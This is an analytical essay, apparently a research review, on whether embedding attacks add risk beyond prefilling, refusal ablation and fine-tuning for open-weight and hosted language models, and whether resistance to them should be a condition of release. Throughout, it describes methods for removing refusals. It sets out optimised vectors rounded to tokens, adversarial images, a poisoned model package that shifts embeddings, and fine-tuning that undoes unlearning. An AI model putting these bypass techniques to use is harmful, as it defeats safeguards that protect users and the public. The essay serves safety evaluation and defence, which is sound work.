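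Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer even with the abstract in the prompt. An embedding attack might help an attacker here, because it can beat circuit breaking. But fine-tuning the model and then pasting in the text defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried, so here too the attacker has an alternative that works. The main weakness of a well-filtered model is that it can use text somebody gives it, and fine-tuning can get past the defences added to prevent this.

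O'Brien now thinks that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper was too optimistic. In 2025 he relied partly on the argument that someone who already has the dangerous text may gain little from a chatbot that repeats it, which he now regards as a mistake. He writes that he knows how to code, yet still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A capable agent with a search tool could also find the text by itself.

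The experiments were also limited to small models without chat training, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions in a single subject. The unfiltered model answered only half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so there wasn't much knowledge for the filter to keep out. A much larger model might infer some of the filtered material from the general biology left in its training data.

Filtering also seems to work only against requests that depend on specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that writing abuse, or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't depend on a small set of precise facts that a filter can remove. For requests like these, an attacker can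 start with prefilling or ablation, much as with any other model.

### A filtered model in practice

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified these figures.

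The filtered version failed 19% of the time instead of 9.5%, but still did better than the model it replaced. Filtering left much more ability intact than in *Deep Ignorance*, where scores were near chance, perhaps because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps most of its hacking ability, an attacker only needs to get past any refusals, as with an ordinary model, and would probably try prefilling, ablation or a simple retry before an embedding attack. Recovering the missing 9.5 points would take fine-tuning on the right material, or a prompt that contains it, and optimised vectors are unlikely to help.

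## Hosted models whose weights the attacker does not hold

An attacker who reaches a model only through a chat window can't ablate its refusals, and can't fine-tune it unless the operator sells that service. If embedding attacks worked on such models, they could therefore add much more risk there than on models anyone can download. But the attacker would need a way to send vectors to the server, and would usually need the weights to compute them.

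| Service | Can a user send vectors? | Can an attacker compute them? | Can a user change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model that takes only text | No | No | No |
| Hosted copy of an open-weight model that takes only text | No | Yes, on a downloaded copy | Only on a downloaded copy |
| Service that accepts input vectors | Yes | If the weights are public | Usually not |
| Service that accepts images or audio | Indirectly, through the file | If the weights are public | Usually not |
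| Service that sells fine-tuning | Usually not | If the weights are public | Yes, through the training data |

Embedding attacks can reach further than fine-tuning only where the first two answers are yes and the last is no.

### Turning vectors into words

A text-only service receives characters and looks up the vectors itself. Llama 2's lookup table has 32,000 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the tokens are sparsely scattered among the possible vectors. To send an optimised vector as text, the attacker has to replace it with the nearest token, which is usually too far away to have the same effect. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the search ended at (0.2, −0.15), and the nearest token was at (0.02, −0.01). Rounding would move the vector by 0.23, about ten times the length of the token's own vector. A move that large undoes the many small steps the search took to lower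 the loss.

Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, measured how badly rounding fails and tried to fix it. They noticed that most token vectors lie close to their average, ē, and added a penalty that keeps the optimised vectors in that crowded region:

loss = L + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − ē‖²

Here L is the usual loss for the agreeable opening, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After the search, they rounded each vector to the nearest token and used the resulting text as the attack. The table gives success rates on 200 harmful requests under the stricter of their two harmfulness thresholds.

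| Model | Soft prompts, rounded | Search over mixtures of tokens, rounded | Search with the penalty, rounded | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 7% | 31.5% | 10% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14% | 18.5% | 48% | 21% | 41% |
| Falcon 7B | 13% | 19% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 38.5% | 60.5% | 45% | 55% |
| MPT 7B | 17% | 22.5% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

Rounded soft prompts did worst on every model. Even their 24.5% on Mistral may have little to do with the attack, because Mistral models often comply with plain requests and the comparison has no plain-request baseline. The new method did at least as well as both text attacks on all five models and was nearly 100 times as fast as GCG. By contrast, a method for closing the same gap underperformed in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*.

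The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. On Llama 2, the new search scored 26.5% without it, compared with 5% for rounded soft prompts, so most of the gain there came from other changes to the search. The penalty mattered more on Vicuna, where the search scored 17.5% without it and 48% with it.

These figures apply when the attacker has the weights of the model under attack. For a closed model, the attacker has to run the search on another model and hope the resulting text also works on the closed one. When Jacob Chacko and colleagues optimised text on Llama 2 and tried it on other models, the text succeeded on 19.5% of requests to Vicuna, 8.5% to Falcon, 35% to Mistral and 11.5% to MPT. All four rates are well below those from running the search directly on each model, even for Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The researchers didn't test the method on models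 they could reach only through an interface.

Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which GCG text transferred from small open models to large closed ones. Against a closed model, searching among vectors is therefore a faster way to produce an existing kind of attack. The resulting strings also look unnatural, and Jacob Chacko and colleagues note that operators can detect them with filters for improbable text.

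A hosted copy of an open-weight model is an easier target, because the attacker can run the search on the same model and paste in the result. But the search needs at least as much computing power as running the model, so anyone who can run the search can also run an ablated copy, with no operator watching the requests.

### An attacked model as a writer

Schwinn and colleagues used a different method to get text from an embedding attack. They optimised universal vectors for Llama 2 on half of the HarmBench requests, then asked the attacked model to write jailbreaks for the other half. The prompt described the task as a robustness test and included the harmful request and the answer that another model should give. They collected 200 jailbreaks for each request, one from each step of the search, and reported a success rate of 43.6%. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks,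 and the success rate was 0%.

It isn't clear whether 43.6% is the share of all the jailbreaks that worked or the share of requests for which at least one of the 200 worked. In the second case, each jailbreak would need only a 0.29% chance of working, if the chances were equal and independent. Schwinn and colleagues also don't name the model on which they tested the jailbreaks. They take the result as a sign that embedding attacks could carry over to proprietary models, but they report no test on one.

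The 0% reflects Llama 2's refusal to write jailbreaks. Once the vectors had removed that refusal, the model could write them with its ordinary writing ability, so a fine-tuned or ablated Llama 2 could probably have written them too. Schwinn and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but Struppek and colleagues had an abliterated model write most of their prefills. An attacker can download an abliterated model that is larger and newer than Llama 2 7B to write jailbreaks, so I expect little added risk from this route.

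### Servers that accept vectors

Some server software lets users send vectors directly, including vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* says that the operator has to switch the feature on when starting the server, and should do so only for trusted users. It gives this warning because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program, and doesn't mention refusals.

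Several products built on vLLM follow the same rule. The feature is off unless the operator enables it in NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*. NVIDIA requires a similar setting in Dynamo, its system for serving models at scale, and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes one for Amazon's own AI chips. SGLang, another open-source server, may be more permissive. Its documentation lists input vectors among the ordinary fields of a request and mentions no setting that the operator must enable first, although it mentions such a setting for some other fields.

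These pages describe software that companies can install, and don't show how many public services enable the feature. Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial interfaces mostly accept only natural language.

Accepting vectors from users has already caused a more conventional security problem. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, published in November 2025, describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded them. A malicious file could corrupt the server's memory, which could crash the server or possibly let the sender run code on it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1. An attacker who could run code on the server might be able to alter the model directly instead of using an embedding attack.

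Even without such a flaw, a user who can send vectors often has simpler options. One of vLLM's two interfaces takes the whole formatted prompt as vectors, including any system prompt and the markers that show who is speaking. The user could therefore leave out the operator's safety instructions and prefill the start of the model's answer with the vectors of ordinary words. SGLang lets users require an answer to match a given pattern, which could fix its opening words in much the same way.

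Optimised vectors would matter more on a server whose model resists prefilling, such as one with circuit breaking. If the weights are public, though, the attacker can fine-tune a private copy and ignore the server. The server is worth attacking only if it offers something the copy lacks, such as a connection to private documents or enough computing power to run a very large model. An attacker could rent powerful machines for a few hours to compute universal vectors, then use them on somebody else's server for months. An ablated copy made on the same machines would still need somewhere to run afterwards. Universal vectors therefore have an advantage over fine-tuning, but only if the server's operator accepts vectors from strangers and doesn't check the answers.

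Vectors can also get past filters that check the text of a request. NVIDIA presents them as a privacy feature, because an application can convert sensitive text into vectors before sending it. In NVIDIA's worked example, the vectors come straight from the model's lookup table, so anyone with the table could turn them back into words. Optimised vectors don't match any words, so a text filter can't check them. The operator could reject every vector that isn't in the table, but that would also block other uses that NVIDIA recommends, such as specialised embedding models. A filter on the answers would still work, because the answers are ordinary text.

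Embedding attacks could add risk if a closed model ran on a server that accepted vectors. Users would need the model's lookup table, or a compatible one, to produce sensible vectors, so the operator might publish the table and keep the rest of the weights private. Attackers then couldn't calculate gradients or fine-tune a copy, but they could still add random noise to a request's embeddings. Dubey and colleagues tested noise only on models they ran themselves, so it is only an inference that noise would work here. If it did, the added risk would be clear, but the operator could avoid it by accepting only text.

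### Images and sound

An attacker can influence a model's input vectors through an ordinary interface by sending images. A typical model that accepts images cuts a picture into small squares, and an encoder turns each square into a vector. Another layer converts these vectors to the length of token embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Every step is a smooth calculation, so an attacker with the weights can work out how to change each pixel to make a particular answer more likely. Audio models process sound similarly, starting from the thousands of numbers that describe each second of a recording.

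Rounding damages an image attack much less than a text attack. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers, each usually with 256 possible levels. Rounding a number to the nearest level moves it by at most 0.2% of its range, so most of the attack survives in the saved file. The attacker has less freedom than in a direct embedding attack, because the encoder can't produce every possible vector. Some servers remove this limit. SGLang, for example, lists image vectors that the user has already computed as an accepted input.

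In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found that the text attacks of the time couldn't reliably break aligned chat models, while altered images easily made image-reading models misbehave. GCG soon made text attacks much stronger, so this contrast is mostly of historical interest. The paper's image attack also required the target's weights.

An attacker without a closed model's weights can optimise an image on another model, but the image may not work on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested such transfer on more than 40 image-reading models with public weights. The images jailbroke the models they were optimised on but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Transfer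 partly succeeded only between near-identical models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. It improved when the image was optimised on a large group of models very similar to the target.

An attacker rarely has a near-copy of a leading closed model, so these results suggest that images are a poor way to attack one, although newer encoders could behave differently. A commercial product built on an open-weight model with light further training looks more vulnerable. The attacker could optimise an image on the public version and upload it to the product, even if the operator does not accept vector input.

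The attacker in that case could still fine-tune the public version. But changing a private copy does not affect anyone else's assistant, so fine-tuning is no substitute if the aim is to hijack one, for instance by placing an altered image on a web page that the assistant will read. The relevant alternative is then malicious text on the same page, and the image adds risk only if it succeeds where text fails or escapes notice where text would not.

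Operators can limit these inputs too. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* explains that Dynamo rejects requests containing media unless the operator has enabled media input, to avoid accidentally processing media from untrusted sources. Leaving media input disabled is practical for an internal text service, but not for a product whose users expect to upload photographs.

### Services that sell fine-tuning

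Services that sell fine-tuning let an attacker fine-tune a closed model that embedding attacks can't reach. The customer uploads training examples as text, and the operator changes the weights or trains an adapter. Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training this way in 2023. Operators can screen training examples and test the resulting model, so an attacker may have to disguise the data.

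Some servers blur this distinction by letting users choose an adapter. A request to SGLang, for example, can include the location of an adapter for the server to apply. If an operator let users supply their own adapters, an attacker could train one on a downloaded copy of the model and use it on the server. An embedding attack would then add as little risk as it does on the attacker's own computer.

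### Tampering with a model that other people use

*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes what looks like an ordinary copy of an open-weight model for others to run, with the original weights and some extra code. When a user's request matches an entry in a list prepared in advance, the code alters the embeddings of the request's dangerous words, and the model answers a request it would normally refuse. The attack is meant to leave responses to harmless requests unchanged.

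The alteration can be as small as adding a number, β, to one coordinate, d, of a token's embedding:

ê_d = e_d + β

If β is small, the model still refuses. If β is very large, the model misreads the word, so that a question about a bomb might become one about a comb, or it produces nonsense. At values in between, it sometimes interprets the request correctly and answers it. The attacker can find a suitable value by trial and error, without calculating gradients.

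Yuan and colleagues first explored this on Llama 2 with ten harmful questions. They picked coordinates at random and found the same three ranges for each: refusal, a mixture of harmful and partly off-topic answers, and loss of meaning. They suggest that particular dimensions of the embedding carry the harmful intent, but the evidence for this is weak if randomly chosen coordinates work. The results are equally consistent with refusal breaking down under many kinds of disturbance, as it does under random noise.

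The full method had an average success rate of 96.43% in tests of 150 harmful requests on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. This mainly shows that an attacker can find a value that works for a known request. A published model would also receive requests the attacker hadn't anticipated, and the prepared list would have to cover them.

The attack harms whoever relies on the model's refusals. Because the code responds to harmful requests, someone who asks for a cooking recipe is unlikely to notice anything. But a company that offers the model to schoolchildren could find that it answers questions the official version refuses.

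The attacker's main alternative is to publish altered weights. An ablated model needs no extra code and also complies with requests nobody anticipated, but a simple hash check would reveal that its weights don't match the official ones. The poisoned package passes that check, and Yuan and colleagues emphasise that their method leaves no trace in the parameters or the prompt. But the package contains code that the official release doesn't. In Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, users must opt in before code that comes with a model can run.

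An attacker whose code runs on the victim's computer has better options than altering embeddings. The code could ablate the model's activations during inference, which also leaves the weights unchanged and needs no list of expected requests. The code could also steal the victim's files.

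## Whether resistance to embedding attacks should be a condition of release

A third view is that developers could use embedding attacks to test a model before release, even if no real attacker would choose them. This view depends on whether developers would learn something from the attacks that they would miss with other tests and whether they should hold back a model that fails, rather than on whether the attacks add risk.

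### A model that was supposed to forget

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it 55 short-answer questions and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords. The attack optimised vectors to produce an agreeable opening, as usual, and none of the openings contained the answer.

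| Model | Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | Asking once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned | Asking plainly | 3.6% |
| Unlearned | Two earlier extraction methods | 7.2% and 9.0% |
| Unlearned | Separate vectors for each question | 20.0–25.5% |
| Unlearned | One set of vectors for all questions | 25.5–30.9% |
| Unlearned | Sampling 100 answers, with no attack | 27.8% |
| Unlearned | Embedding attack plus sampling | 38.2% |

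The original model got 19 questions right, the unlearned model got two, and the best embedding attack recovered 17. This comparison favours the attack, because the original model had one try per question while the attack succeeded if any of 20 answers was correct. With 20 tries, the original would probably have scored higher. Combining the attack with repeated sampling gave 38.2%, more than the original's score, even though the unlearned model can hardly have known more about Harry Potter than the original did.

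Sampling alone did nearly as well as the attack. Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 answers per question at a setting that makes word choice more random, and found a correct answer to 27.8% of the questions. The attack succeeded on only about two more questions. It needed fewer answers, but a developer who asked each question 100 times would also have discovered that the unlearning had failed.

The experiment also has no control for lucky guesses. A model that was never trained on the books might produce some of the keywords in 20 or 100 tries, and nobody measured how many. A second test partly addresses this by using invented facts that a model couldn't know from elsewhere. The researchers taught these facts to Llama 2 and then made it unlearn some of them. The attack raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.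 An answer can share words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong, but guessing is a less likely explanation here.

The vectors probably didn't supply the answers either. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised them on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, the vectors still recovered answers to 28.6% of the others. This gives embedding attacks an advantage over fine-tuning as a test of whether knowledge remains in a model. If a model answers a question only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have taught it the answer. A few vectors optimised on different questions can hardly have done that, so the knowledge was still in the model.

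However, a tester can get much the same assurance by fine-tuning on harmless text. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of weapons-relevant biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned the best model from each method for a single step on biology papers without hazardous content. For six of the eight, this raised the score on the WMDP-Bio test by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless papers is unlikely to teach a model that much, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

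### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether tampering with a model shows how it would respond to new text attacks. They saved eight versions of the model from each unlearning method and added one released by TAR's developers, for a total of 65 models. They ran five text attacks on each, along with six forms of tampering that included an embedding attack, changes to deeper activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmful or harmless text.

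Models that were more vulnerable to the embedding attack also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. The better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, so a developer could use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what text attacks might achieve.

Tampering results improved predictions only modestly. With four predictors, predictions based on text attacks alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the results of the worst text attack, and adding tampering attacks raised it to 0.83. The share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%.

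The link was weaker for a private attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, and pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success, but the embedding attack was no longer a clear predictor. Tampering results on WMDP-Bio were also poor predictors of scores on AISI's own biology test, once the researchers had controlled for the general similarity of the two tests. The researchers studied refusals, rather than unlearning, in only nine models, which is few for either of the results they found. Tampering had no reliable correlation with the standard text attacks, but it correlated well with a commercial attack that runs over several turns of conversation. All of the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so other families may behave differently.

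WMDP-Bio is also a multiple-choice test, so some of the apparent recovery under the embedding attack could come from better test-taking. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this of their own attack.

Even a strong correlation would matter mostly to developers of hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model has more reason to test fine-tuning itself, which was also cheaper here. The embedding attack needed 600 forward passes through the model and 600 backward passes to calculate gradients, compared with 1 to 16 of each for fine-tuning, although the passes weren't all the same size. (The detailed settings list some fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps, which doesn't match the figure of 16, but these are still far shorter.)

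### What a pass or a fail proves

Suppose a developer decides to release a model only if the worst attack within a budget *b* stays below a harm limit. For a model M, the worst case is

worst(M, *b*) = max over attacks *a* that cost at most *b* of harm(M, *a*)

and the rule is to release M only if worst(M, *b*) ≤ limit.

Suppose a model fails if any attack gets it to complete more than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks. If an embedding attack gets it to complete 35, the model fails regardless of the other tests. If the embedding attack gets it to complete only 5, the model could still fail, because fine-tuning might get it to complete 90.

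Before a model fails the test, however, someone has to check what its answers would let an attacker do, because attack success rate alone doesn't measure harm. The attack also has to fit the budget, which isn't hard for the small models in most of these studies.

Whether a model passes an embedding attack test depends heavily on the tester's effort. Models with circuit breaking mostly withstood their developers' embedding attack, but not a later one by Schwinn and Geisler. If a rule required models to withstand one particular embedding attack, developers could train against that attack without addressing the rest of the problem. Casper and colleagues have the same worry about tampering tests in general, since a lack of shared tests may encourage developers to game their evaluations with superficial safeguards.

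The embedding test changes the release decision only if the embedding attack exceeds the limit while every other attack stays under it. The test might still save time as a first check, but prefilling and ablation usually do that with less work.

Requiring every open-weight model to resist embedding attacks would also block the release of some models that pose little danger. Soft prompts nearly always defeated Qwen2.5-1.5B in Dubey and colleagues' tests, so the requirement would rule it out, even though a model that small would seldom be much help with anything dangerous.

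The test also can't rank models if they all fail it, as they did when Schwinn and colleagues ran it in 2024. A graded measure would be more useful, such as how much computation an attacker needs to get the first correct dangerous answer, or how many dangerous tasks the model completes once it stops refusing.

### Refusing is not the same as lacking the ability

A model can score zero on a dangerous test because it refuses to answer or because it doesn't know the answer. The two results look the same until somebody removes the refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure ability and willingness separately and multiply them:

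effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. Most of these questions are harmless in themselves, so few models refuse them. The toolkit can also record an answer when the model would otherwise refuse, because it checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as the first token. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing. For biology, Dombrowski and colleagues used 283 questions written by another language model.

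If a model has 80% accuracy and complies with 4% of dangerous questions, the product of accuracy and compliance is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. If ablation raises compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the product rises to 0.72, because the owner can now use knowledge the model already contained.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in five Llama 3 models. Accuracy in biology ranged from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% with the safeguards and reached up to 95% without them. A developer who tested only the original models would have found roughly the same low product of accuracy and compliance at most sizes, although the larger models knew much more.

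The researchers call the difference between the two products the safety gap. The gap shows how much a developer relies on removable safeguards. A release decision should instead use the product after those safeguards are removed, because even an unsafe model has a gap of zero if it never refuses.

The product is an imperfect measure of harm. Because each question has four options, a model that knows nothing and always complies would still score about 0.25. The product also combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on dangerous ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering the dangerous ones. They found that fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, without a similar drop in multiple-choice accuracy. Ablation barely affected answer quality.

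The toolkit removes safeguards by fine-tuning or ablation, and doesn't include embedding attacks. Adding them would probably raise compliance and barely change accuracy, as ablation does. If ablation has already raised compliance to 95%, an embedding attack can add very little to the product of compliance and accuracy.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer can assume that a model's refusals will be removed and test how dangerous the model could become, instead of testing whether the refusals survive. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss-120b and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

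They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and separately in hacking.

In one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's hosted model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. Training in hacking made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused hacking tasks. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints.

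According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

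An embedding attack would have added little to this study. Refusals were already close to zero, and the researchers had used far more computing power than such an attack needs. Fine-tuning could also show what the model might learn, which an embedding attack probably can't.

The study still doesn't prove that the worst case is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data didn't cover all the relevant skills and that better software around the model might have improved its performance. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what those could do, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach a high level of risk. A fixed limit on harm avoids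 this problem.

### Cheaper and broader tests

Almost any developer could afford ablation, while OpenAI's study would be too expensive for most outside testers to repeat. Adam Hadley, head of Tech Against Terrorism, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that developers should try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none, may be the right response. In his organisation's tests of 27 models, two whose safeguards other people had already removed complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests.

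Hadley writes that he knows of no developer that has published such a test for a major open-weight release. OpenAI's study comes close, reporting that refusals fell to nearly zero, but OpenAI removed them by fine-tuning rather than with an embedding attack.

As with embedding attacks, a model trained to resist ablation may still fail under fine-tuning. Ablation also can't show what a model might learn from new data. It is more useful for removing refusals before measuring capability, since it takes little compute.

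*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, the ICML workshop paper whose training-free attacks got past defences against fine-tuning, recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release. Testing all three would catch more failures than any one method. It could easily leave out embedding attacks, though, because a tester might use only ordinary text for the prompts and only ablation for the representations. Adding an embedding attack wouldn't require much new software, since the public toolkit from Hossain and colleagues already includes one alongside fine-tuning.

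A developer could sensibly start by using prefilling and ablation to bypass the model's refusals, then measure what it can do. If the model already exceeds the limit, the developer can stop testing. If it doesn't, the developer can fine-tune it on relevant data with several settings. An embedding attack is most worth running on a model that stays under the limit in all these tests, especially if its developer claims to have removed knowledge from it or made it hard to alter.

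### What developers and governments require

Casper and colleagues found in March 2026 that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models included no tampering tests. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They write that the field has no standard procedure for tampering tests.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision to release depends entirely on the developer's own judgement. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They suggest stricter conditions for more capable models, which would avoid blocking a weak model just because its refusals are easy to remove.

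In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed government agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. According to CTC Sentinel, the order also called for a classified benchmark of advanced hacking capabilities, which would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". A capability threshold like this fits a harm limit better than a rule about one attack would. But if a model refuses some of the benchmark's tasks, reviewers will underestimate its capabilities unless they remove the refusals first.

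None of these sources makes resistance to embedding attacks a condition of release. OpenAI's study used fine-tuning, and Hadley's proposal concerns ablation. Casper and colleagues come closest, because they want testers to consider a wide range of tampering, including attacks on a model's internal vectors.

### Three invented models

In this invented example, a developer has three models and will release a model's weights only if no affordable attack gets it to complete more than 30 of 100 dangerous tasks. Experts check every answer. The table compares this rule with a simpler one, under which a model must refuse at least 80 of the 100 requests during an embedding attack.

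| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered under an embedding attack | 98 | 12 | 90 |
| Tasks completed after an embedding attack | 6 | 9 | 52 |
| Tasks completed after ablation | 7 | 64 | 18 |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 11 | 71 | 24 |
| Decision if the model must resist embedding attacks | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
| Decision based on the worst attack | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

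Model A answers almost everything under attack, but most of its answers are wrong because it has little knowledge of the subject. Even after fine-tuning, it completes only 11 tasks. The simpler rule would block the release of a fairly harmless model.

Model B resists the embedding attack and would pass the simpler rule. Anyone who downloaded it could ablate or fine-tune it and get it to do most of the tasks. Its developer should keep the weights private but could offer it as a hosted model with filters and monitoring.

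Model C resists ablation and fine-tuning, so its developer would have released it if not for the embedding test. It is the only model for which that test changes the decision under the worst-attack rule. The 52 completed tasks show that the model still has the dangerous knowledge, so the developer might train a new version without that material and test it again. Circuit breaking seemed to produce models like C in 2024, but later tests showed that fine-tuning could defeat that defence too.
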